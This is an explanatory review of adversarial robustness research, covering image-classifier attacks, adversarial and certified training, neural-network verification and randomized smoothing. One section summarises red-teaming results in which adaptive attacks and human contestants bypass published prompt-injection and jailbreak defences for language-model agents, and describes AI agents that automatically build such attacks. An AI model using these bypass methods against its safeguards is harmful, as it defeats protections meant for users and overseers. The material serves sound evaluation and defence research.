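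A standard test makes results comparable, but the upper bound it gives on robustness may be tight for one defence and loose for another. AutoAttack suits a model that takes an image and returns class scores in the ordinary way. It may do badly against a mechanism its designers did not anticipate, and new defences often use such mechanisms. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they attacked.

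Masking is still a problem. Talluri describes two cases from 2025. The first involves diffusion-based purification, which adds noise to an image and has an image generator remove it before classification. This defence had seemed robust because evaluators calculated the gradient through the generator incorrectly and tried too few random runs. When researchers corrected both faults, the robustness collapsed, even for versions that took a majority vote over several runs. In the second, another group found that adversarial training with TRADES masks gradients at some settings.

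Attacks also improve. *SDM* (2026) presents a new white-box attack that achieves state-of-the-art success rates with similar compute to earlier methods. Once a test is fixed and public, developers can also tune a defence until it passes, deliberately or not. An AutoAttack score is therefore a good minimum requirement, but a new kind of defence should also be tested against an attack designed specifically for it.

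### The same mistakes with language models

Evaluators of language models mostly started again with fixed tests, collecting jailbreaks or injected instructions that had worked on earlier models and counting how many still worked. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each defence. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

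The twelve defences were of four kinds. Three changed the prompt by marking which text to trust, repeating the user's request after the untrusted material, or adding text optimised to prevent harmful answers. Three trained the model on examples of attacks. Four added a separate filter to flag suspicious text. The last two relied on a secret. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a hidden word after reading the input. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent tries to take the same actions.

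Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the twelve on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does tasks such as handling messages and travel bookings while reading material that contains injected instructions. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, they ran both the benchmark's fixed attack and an automated adaptive search:

| Defence | Kind | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search |
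|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Secret | 0% | 89% |

The eighth, MetaSecAlign, is a trained model. Its developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. On other benchmarks, adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against the optimised prompt (RPO) and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, a training method. They also bypassed Data Sentinel and StruQ, another training method, in every case. The twelve results come from different benchmarks and attacks, so they cannot be used to rank the defences.

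A fixed attack can be too weak to show whether a defence works. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the fixed attack had a success rate of 0% both with no defence and with each of the seven defences in the table. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time with no defence and between 47% and 81% of the time with one. Some defences therefore made attacks on that model harder, although Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search would close much of the gap. PIGuard, the most resistant filter, also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, from 74% to 39% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

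The strongest human attackers outperformed automated search. They came from a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. However, the best individual who attempted all 29 still did slightly better than the search, with a success rate of 75%.

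Some defences withstand adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues left out those that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted material, because the attack is bound to fail in most of the scenarios they used. *AutoDojo* (2026) used adaptive attacks to test ten defences against prompt injection. Five of them had kept the fixed attack's success rate near its minimum. The adaptive attack succeeded more often than the fixed one against four of these, but not against the fifth, Progent. Defences that change the system around the model, instead of the model or its prompt, tended to withstand attacks best.

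### AI agents as attackers

Adaptive attacks are scarce because they take an expert's time. AutoAdvExBench measures whether AI agents could build them instead. An agent receives a defence's code, and sometimes the paper describing it, and must produce 1,000 altered images within a set budget. The agent breaks the defence if accuracy on those images falls below half the clean accuracy. The benchmark has 51 real implementations of image defences from 46 papers, and 24 tidied-up versions from a self-study course.

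Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report in the version of *AutoAdvExBench* presented at ICML in July 2025 that their strongest group of agents broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the real defences. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke almost as many exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real defences.

An earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, shows where agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 real defences. In half of its 40 failures, it did not get the defended classifier running in a usable form. It obtained a gradient for 22 defences and a working single-step attack for 13. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that version lacks. Survival for such a reason is not evidence that a defence is robust.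 Carlini and colleagues also caution that they may have run some defences with poor settings, so a success on the benchmark does not definitively break the published method.

These attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Coding agents have improved greatly since mid-2025, so the percentages are best read as a lower bound on what agents can do now.

Agents have already gone further against language models. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents a library of existing attack algorithms, a script for scoring new ones and a fixed computing budget, then left them to propose, test and refine ideas without human help. The resulting white-box algorithms outperformed all of the 30-plus existing methods in the comparison. The agents did much worse without the library, so they were building on human work. Even so, the 2020 view that adaptive attacks cannot be automated now looks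 too strong. It was right about fixed programs, but an agent can read a defence's code and change its approach.

### Judging a claimed evaluation

How strong an attack must be depends on what the developer claims about the defence. If the developer claims only that a filter blocks jailbreaks copied from the internet, a collection of such jailbreaks is a fair test. Nasr and colleagues grant that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attackers. If the claim is robustness within a threat model, the evaluator should not limit the attack's computing power. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. A developer who wants credit for making attacks expensive should instead claim that they are expensive and report the cost.

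A reader can check most evaluations with a few questions:

- Does the claim state its full threat model?
- Did someone design an attack after the defence was final, with full knowledge of it, and aim at the whole system, including any filter or preprocessing?
- Does the same attack succeed against the undefended model? If not, failure against the defended one is uninformative.
- Does success approach 100% as the budget grows, and do gradient attacks beat random and black-box ones?
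- If the defence is random, did the attacker average over many draws?
- Do the results include a standard suite where one exists, and count an input as safe only if it survived every attack?
- Have people other than the developers tried to break it, with access to the code and a reason to succeed? For language models, did skilled humans try as well as programs?

A defence can pass on every point and still fall to an attack that nobody has thought of. Because one successful attack is enough to break it, a defender has to rule out every possible attack, and no finite list of failed attacks can do that. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". That failure is stronger evidence when capable people have tried hard to break the defence. The adversarial training of Madry and colleagues earned some confidence in 2018 because it kept its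 claimed accuracy under attacks that broke most of the other defences at the same conference. However, an evaluator needs a proof to establish that no attack within ε can succeed on a given image.

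## Does training on attacks make a model robust, and what does it cost?

In adversarial training, a developer attacks a model while it is still learning and teaches it the correct labels for the altered inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014 with their single-step attack, and Madry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in 2017. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

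minimum over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [maximum of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over every δ of size at most ε].

The maximization inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimization outside them is the defender's. If a developer could calculate the inner maximum exactly, a low enough value would prove that no allowed change to a training image causes an error. Projected gradient descent only approximates that maximum, so the trained model has no such guarantee.

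Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describe a typical recipe for CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. One training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 images with their correct labels.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run ten steps of projected gradient descent on each image, with a step size of 2/255 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.
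3. Calculate a loss that covers both the original and the altered images.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce that loss.

The next batch needs fresh attacks, because the new weights have different weak points.

The loss in step 3 is usually TRADES, which adds the ordinary loss on the original image to β times the difference between the model's outputs on the original and altered versions. A larger β puts more emphasis on robustness.

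Each TRADES training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. A rough count gives the same figure. Suppose that running the network forwards, tracing the gradient back to the input, and calculating the gradient for the weights each take one unit of computation. An ordinary step then takes three units. Ten attack steps need only the first two operations, so they take 20. TRADES also needs one extra forward run for comparison and a full three-unit step on each of the two versions of the image, which brings the total to 27.

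Adversarial training withstood the attacks that broke most other defences in 2018 because it changes only the model's weights. It adds nothing that hides the gradient, so gradient attacks work as intended, but the developer has already trained the model to resist a similar search. According to RobustBench, the model from Madry and colleagues had 47% accuracy under earlier attacks and still has 44.04% under AutoAttack. Four other defences from 2019 and 2020 on the same list have less than 2% accuracy under AutoAttack.

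### The best scores on image benchmarks

*VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, lists MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack. MeanSparse takes a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. The 75.28% figure is too high. RobustBench reports that accuracy falls to 73.10% when the attacker replaces that operation's gradient with a usable one. The network without MeanSparse scores 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy, and led the leaderboard in April 2026.

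In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues report that a model missing from that leaderboard scored higher, with 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. Their model is a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns how the patches relate. Most earlier leaders were WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks. Their transformer has no added mechanism that might interfere with gradients, so AutoAttack is a suitable test. An attacker can still make the best model fail on about one image in four.

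Wu and colleagues also reached 86.06% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and 44.07% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. The top ImageNet entry in *VanillaBench* at 4/255 is another MeanSparse model. Its score of 62.12% may also be too high.

These scores depend heavily on model size and training data. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, applied standard adversarial training to a small network, ResNet-18, using only the original CIFAR-10 images. The network reached 44.28% under AutoAttack, about the same as Madry and colleagues' model from eight years earlier.

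### How far can scale go?

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effect of scale by training WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million computer-generated images. They fitted the results to a formula for the loss under attack. With perfect generated data, it is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and the other symbols are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the one in TRADES). The first two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow, but E remains.

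The formula implied that the previous record-holding model was too large for its amount of training data. With the same training compute, a network less than a third of its size scored 71.59%, compared with the earlier model's 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a larger model that scored 73.71%.

The formula also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% and that matching people would take about 10^30 operations, roughly a billion times the compute behind the 73.71% model. The compute estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates that far from one family of networks. Wu and colleagues' transformer, from a different family, has since improved on 73.71% by only 1.3 points.

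Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team label the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best model, to find out where the ceiling comes from. If people would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, the labellers' average accuracy across all 10,000 images would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. In 727 of the images that fooled the model, the attack had erased the original object or replaced it with something that looked like another class. Removing those 727 images raised the model's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

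The close match between the two 90% figures is partly luck. People scored about 25 points higher on the unaltered versions of the 2,629 images, but still got roughly one in nine wrong. The images they got wrong even without alteration account for about three of the ten points that people lost. The study had only three human participants, and the attacks targeted the model, not them. But the invalid images are still a problem for the benchmark, because a budget of 8/255 is sometimes large enough to change the right answer on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. A score of 100% is therefore not a sensible target.

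### The cost in clean accuracy

A robust model's clean accuracy means little without the accuracy of an ordinary model for comparison, and papers on robustness rarely give one. *VanillaBench* supplies it for all 186 robust models on RobustBench's four tracks. It compares each with the best ordinary model on the same dataset and with an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture. These are the average differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points:

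| Track | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Against the best ordinary model | Against a same or similar architecture | Against exactly the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

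The comparison with the best ordinary model shows how much accuracy a buyer would give up by choosing a robust model. But it overstates the effect of adversarial training, because the best ordinary models also have better architectures. Matching models by architecture helps separate the effect of training from that of architecture. However, 94 of the 184 matches use a related network because nobody has published a result for an ordinarily trained version of the exact one. The last column excludes those 94, which leaves ten models in the CIFAR-100 comparison.

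The averages also mix good and bad defences. The 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 include the four that keep less than 2% accuracy under attack, and one built for provable robustness whose clean accuracy is 44.73%. The ten most robust models on each track are a better guide to how much clean accuracy robust models currently lose. They trail the best ordinary model by an average of 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 5.7 under ℓ2, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet.

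### Is the trade-off inherent?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. A task similar to the one in their proof shows why. Suppose each input has one strong feature, worth +1 or −1, that matches the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features that each lean towards the label by 0.03, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Together, the weak features predict the label correctly 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every value by 0.06 can make them lean towards the wrong label instead, so a classifier that relies on them is almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. No classifier can have both 99.9% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy on this task, however much data it learns from.

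The proof shows that such tasks exist, but not that recognising photographs is one of them. Other researchers think that better training can remove most of the trade-off, and experiments with more data support them. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, compare CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255:

| Network | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 | AutoAttack accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
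|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.6% | 55.3% | 62.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.1% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.4% | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% | 69.8% |
| ViT-B/2 (transformer) | 50 million | 94.4% | 71.3% | 72.0% |

Clean accuracy and accuracy under the training attack rise together. One reason is that adversarially trained models overfit, so their robustness on new images starts to fall while the training loss is still improving. Generated images reduce this problem. The rows also differ in network and length of training, but Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of data by training one transformer on different mixtures of original and generated images. With only original images, it had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step gradient attack. When nine in ten images were generated,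 these rose to 94.4% and 73.8%.

Huang and colleagues raised both scores again, without changing the training images, by training the classifier to make its internal features resemble those of an image generator. For the transformer in the table, clean accuracy rose by 0.8 points and accuracy under attack by 0.7.

Limited data and model size therefore explain much of the gap in older models, but they may not explain all of it. Wu and colleagues' best model is still nearly four points behind the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model, and the gaps on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are much larger. Nobody has shown whether more data would close these gaps.

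### Protection against other changes

Training against one norm gives partial protection against another. In the table above, the WideResNet-70-16 trained against ℓ∞ changes keeps 69.8% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Wu and colleagues cite a network of the same design that was trained against ℓ2 changes and keeps 84.97%. The network trained against ℓ∞ changes is therefore about 15 points less accurate under ℓ2 attack.

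Models that score about the same under the norm used in training can differ under another norm. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues trained two networks against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, and both scored between 54% and 55% at that budget. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, one scored 50.8% and the other 43.5%.

Protection can be just as uneven for changes that no norm describes well. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) trained networks on photographs overlaid with semi-transparent geometric patterns. The training protected the networks against new shapes but not new colours. They separately tested 36 vision models against attacks such as these patterns, image corruptions and changes of style. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a 13.4-point drop in attack success, compared with 3.2 points for a tenfold increase in training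 data. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so the two effects overlap.

### Adversarial training of language models

The same minimum-of-a-maximum applies to language models, but the inner search is much harder because a prompt is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and an attacker can only swap one token for another. The attacker can use the gradient to find promising swaps, but still has to try many of them, and training would have to repeat this search for every example.

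Developers found a substitute that requires less computation, and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) outlines its history. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In continuous adversarial training, the developer alters those numbers directly, as one might alter the pixels of an image, and trains the model to respond safely anyway. Later methods alter the activations, the numbers that the model's internal layers calculate.

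Altered embeddings usually match no real text, so it is not obvious why training on them should stop a written jailbreak. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, studied linear transformers that solve regression problems, which are far simpler than a chatbot. They proved that allowing larger changes to the embeddings during training gives these models a better guarantee against token-based attacks. They also used the theory to design a training method that improved the balance between resistance to jailbreaks and usefulness in real language models. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, instead gave more weight in training to the attacks that the model handles worst.

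Some recent training methods have sharply reduced attack success in tests. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests training a model so that its activations on a disguised harmful request match those on the plain request. With fixed jailbreak templates and requests held back from training, attack success fell from 62.6% to 0% on Qwen3-8B and from 73.5% to 11.2% on Gemma-4-E4B. Because each test was small, a measured 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.8%. Training the model to match only its answers, not its activations, left attack success at 18.4% on Qwen3-8B but worked about as well as activation matching on some other models.

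Low success rates for fixed attack templates have been misleading before, so the same paper also trains a new attacker from scratch against each defended model. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks almost always succeeded against three trained defences, although the defences' developers had generated their training attacks with hand-written rules and automated search. One of the three, Circuit Breakers, worked on the model's internal activations.

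*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes adversarial training as strengthening a model against the types of attack it was trained on. For images, that can cover most of the threat model, because every allowed change lies within ε of the original image and the training attack searches that whole region. But a jailbreak can be any text, so a search during training reaches only a tiny part of the possibilities.

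Research reviewed by Zimmerli and colleagues found that larger language models were not consistently more robust. Larger models gained more from defensive training than smaller ones did, but for a model of fixed size, extra computation helped the attacker more than the defender.

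## What can be proved about a trained network?

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no change within the budget can alter a network's label for a given image. It works with the margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. If the margin stays above zero for every allowed change and every rival class, no attack within the budget can succeed on that image, including attacks not yet invented. A lower bound above zero on the smallest margin is enough to prove this, so the verifier doesn't need to compute the smallest margin exactly.

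*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, calls a verifier complete if it can decide whether each image is safe, given enough time, and incomplete if it may fail to prove that a safe image is safe. The running time of known complete methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Incomplete methods run much faster but often certify far less than the true safe distance. Unless P equals NP, no fast (polynomial-time) method can always certify even a fixed fraction of that distance.

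### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation, the method which takes the least computation, replaces every number in the network with a range. In one example, a network has inputs x1 = 1.0 and x2 = 0.5, and an attacker may move each by up to 0.1. The network has two hidden units, ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the first unit minus the second, and it serves as the margin.

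1. The inputs range from 0.9 to 1.1 and from 0.4 to 0.6.
2. Their sum ranges from 1.3 to 1.7, and their difference from 0.3 to 0.7.
3. Both ranges are entirely positive, so ReLU leaves them alone.
4. The output is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

The lower bound of 0.6 is above zero, so the proof succeeds, but the true range is narrower, from 0.8 to 1.2. The output could be 0.6 only if the sum were 1.3, which requires x1 = 0.9, and the difference were 0.7, which requires x1 = 1.1. The method doesn't account for both hidden units depending on the same x1.

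For a whole layer with weights W and offsets b, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe each range by its centre and half-width:

new centre = W × old centre + b

new half-width = |W| × old half-width,

where |W| is W without its minus signs. This takes roughly twice the work of running the network normally. The overestimate grows from layer to layer, and in a deep network the final ranges are often too wide to prove anything.

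### Linear relaxation

A better method keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. CROWN, published in 2018, does this by bounding every unit between two straight lines:

1. Find the range of values that can enter each ReLU. If the range is all positive, the ReLU returns its input, and if it is all negative, the ReLU returns zero. Neither case needs an approximation.
2. If the range runs from a negative value l to a positive value u, the ReLU bends in the middle. The line u(z − l) ÷ (u − l), where z is the value entering the ReLU, is never below it. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 is never above it.
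3. Start from the output and substitute these lines backwards, layer by layer. For a lower bound on the output, use the lower line where a unit adds to the output and the upper line where it subtracts.
4. The result is a weighted sum of the inputs. Set each input to its worst allowed value.

In the example, both ReLUs receive only positive numbers. Substitution gives (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 × x2, so the exact output range is 0.8 to 1.2.

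With a larger budget of 0.45, x1 − x2 can be anything from −0.4 to 1.4, so the second ReLU needs an approximation. Its upper line is 0.778 × (x1 − x2) + 0.311. Subtracting that from x1 + x2 gives

output ≥ 0.222 × x1 + 1.778 × x2 − 0.311.

The worst allowed inputs, 0.55 and 0.05, make the right-hand side −0.1. The bound is below zero, so the proof fails, although the true minimum is 0.1. These are the lower bounds at three budgets:

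| Budget | Intervals | Linear relaxation | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 0.45 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

### Branch and bound

A verifier can remove the remaining error by treating a ReLU's two behaviours as separate cases. Branch and bound works like this:

1. Calculate a lower bound for the whole region. If it is above zero, the proof is complete.
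2. Otherwise, pick a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, and split the region into those two cases.
3. Calculate a new bound for each case, and discard every case whose bound is above zero.
4. Split the remaining cases again, until none are left, an attack finds a real counterexample, or time runs out.

At a budget of 0.45, one split is enough. If x1 − x2 is positive, the output is 2 × x2, which is at least 0.1. If x1 − x2 is negative, the second ReLU returns zero and the output is x1 + x2, which is at least 0.6. Both bounds are above zero, so the image is safe.

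With 50 undecided ReLUs there could be 2^50 cases, about a thousand trillion. Good verifiers avoid most of them by tightening the bounds. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent and uses the condition that defines each case. In the example's negative case, x2 must be at least as large as x1, which is at least 0.55, so the lower bound on the output rises from 0.6 to 1.1.

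The annual verifier competition gives an idea of how much these refinements add. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses linear relaxation without branching, proved 544.

### Training networks that verifiers can handle

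Even good verifiers can prove little about most adversarially trained networks. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a seven-layer network against ℓ∞ changes of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The network kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and it failed to verify any of the first ten images.

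Certified training addresses this by including the bounds in the training loss. For each training image, the developer calculates interval bounds on the class scores, then computes the loss with the correct class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, which is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training reduces a lower bound.

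Training with interval bounds has worked best, even though other bounds are tighter. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations. Tighter bounds make the loss change more abruptly as the weights change, so it is harder to minimise. Interval training also pushes the network towards weights for which the interval bounds are tight.

The drawback is that pure interval training restricts the network so much that it loses a lot of clean accuracy. Recent methods therefore mix in some adversarial training. MTL-IBP uses a weighted average,

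loss = α × (interval loss) + (1 − α) × (loss under attack).

SABR calculates intervals for a small box around an adversarial example instead of for the whole region. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, keeps the weighted average but replaces the loss under attack. It trains the network to give, on attacked images, the same probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives on the originals. None of these mixed losses is a true upper bound, so a verifier still has to check the finished network.

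These are recent results on CIFAR-10, all under ℓ∞ budgets. CNN-7 is the seven-layer network, and the two rows for adversarial training are AD-CERT's teachers:

| Budget | Network and training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CNN-7, adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | none of 10 images tried |
| 2/255 | CNN-7, AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
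| 2/255 | CNN-7, MTL-IBP | 83.54% | – | 66.04% |
| 8/255 | CNN-7, adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | none of 10 images tried |
| 8/255 | CNN-7, AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| 8/255 | CNN-7, MTL-IBP | 57.19% | – | 35.49% |
| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |

The MTL-IBP figures come from Ladner and colleagues, and the rest from Melis and colleagues. SortNet's architecture limits how much its output can change for a given change in its input.

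At 8/255, the AD-CERT network has a certified accuracy of 35.84% and an empirical robust accuracy of 36.69%, so its true robust accuracy is between the two. Few measurements in this field are so precise, but the accuracy is low. The best empirical result at the same budget is 74.97%, from Wu and colleagues' transformer, which has 95.76% clean accuracy.

The demand for a proof accounts for only about six of the 39 points between 75% and 36%. The same small network, adversarially trained, reaches 41.99% under AutoAttack, and making it provable lowers that to 36% and lowers clean accuracy by about 20 points. The other 33 points reflect the transformer's architecture and very large training set, neither of which certified training has yet matched.

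Progress at 8/255 has been slow. Kaulen and colleagues carefully tuned plain interval training, a method from 2018, and it certified 35.35% of test images, half a point less than AD-CERT. Newer methods have a clear lead at 2/255, certifying about 65% against 56% for interval training. Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on held-out training images, the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy got worse for every method at 2/255. The proofs for the test images remain valid, but the published percentages overstate how well the networks would do on new images.

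Verification is also slow. Checking the selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and hardly changed the comparison between methods.

### How large a network can be verified?

In the verification competition, every tool gets the same questions and runs on hardware of equal cost. Each question specifies a network, a region of inputs, a property and a time limit, and a tool settles it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams entered that year and one withdrew. The contest had 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN came first.

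It won again in July 2026, when it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the regular track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and no penalties for wrong answers. Its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding agent. These are α,β-CROWN's results on five of the 24 regular benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
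| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 (ImageNet photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every question about VGG16, the largest network in the table, but left 77 open for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer benchmark, also removed the easy questions from it, so the 77 failures overstate how often a verifier would fail on randomly chosen images. The VGG16 benchmark has only 18 questions, ranging from changes to a single pixel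 to changes across the whole image, which is far too few to give a certified accuracy on ImageNet.

Another entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. Nobody has found a counterexample to any of them, but the benchmark contains few if any questions with known counterexamples, so it is a weak test of whether a tool's proofs are correct. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

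The competition also had 60 questions about networks with certified training, of which α,β-CROWN settled 38. The organisers had chosen 18 of the 60 because α,β-CROWN had already failed to settle them in 1,000 seconds. It timed out on only 5% of the 60,000 questions from which they drew the 60. For the MTL-IBP network at 2/255, it timed out on 6.6%, so that network's true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%.

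### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing avoids analysing a network's interior. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a guarantee that holds for any classifier, however large, if it decides by a vote over noisy copies of the input. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, runs the original classifier on each copy, and outputs the most common label.

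A small shift of the image cannot change the vote much, because the noisy copies of the original and of the shifted image largely overlap. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. In the worst case for the defender, all the copies with other labels are on the far side of a flat boundary, and the attacker moves the image straight towards it. A move of ℓ2 length r then reduces the winner's share to

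Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r ÷ σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The winner keeps its majority as long as r is smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the certified radius R is about 0.64. A move of 0.5 would leave the winner with at least 61% of the vote. Cohen and colleagues also gave a slightly stronger version that uses the runner-up's share q:

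R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it by sampling and uses a lower bound that holds with, say, 99.9% confidence. If 90 of 100 copies agree, that bound is only 0.775, and the radius falls to 0.38. If 90,000 of 100,000 agree, the bound is 0.897, and the radius is 0.63. Even if all 100,000 agree, the radius is only about 1.9. The certificate is probabilistic because, for any one image, there is up to a 0.1% chance that sampling error has made the stated radius too large.

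More noise allows larger certified radii but makes images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images and certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Later researchers put a denoiser in front of the classifier to give it a fairly clean image. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues combined an ordinary classifier with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove this kind of noise. They certified 71% accuracy at the same radius without retraining either model.

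Attackers have broken diffusion-based purification, but a smoothing certificate does not depend on how well the denoiser resists attack. The proof treats the denoiser and classifier as one unknown function and uses only its votes. A poor denoiser would lower the certified radius, but the certificate would still hold.

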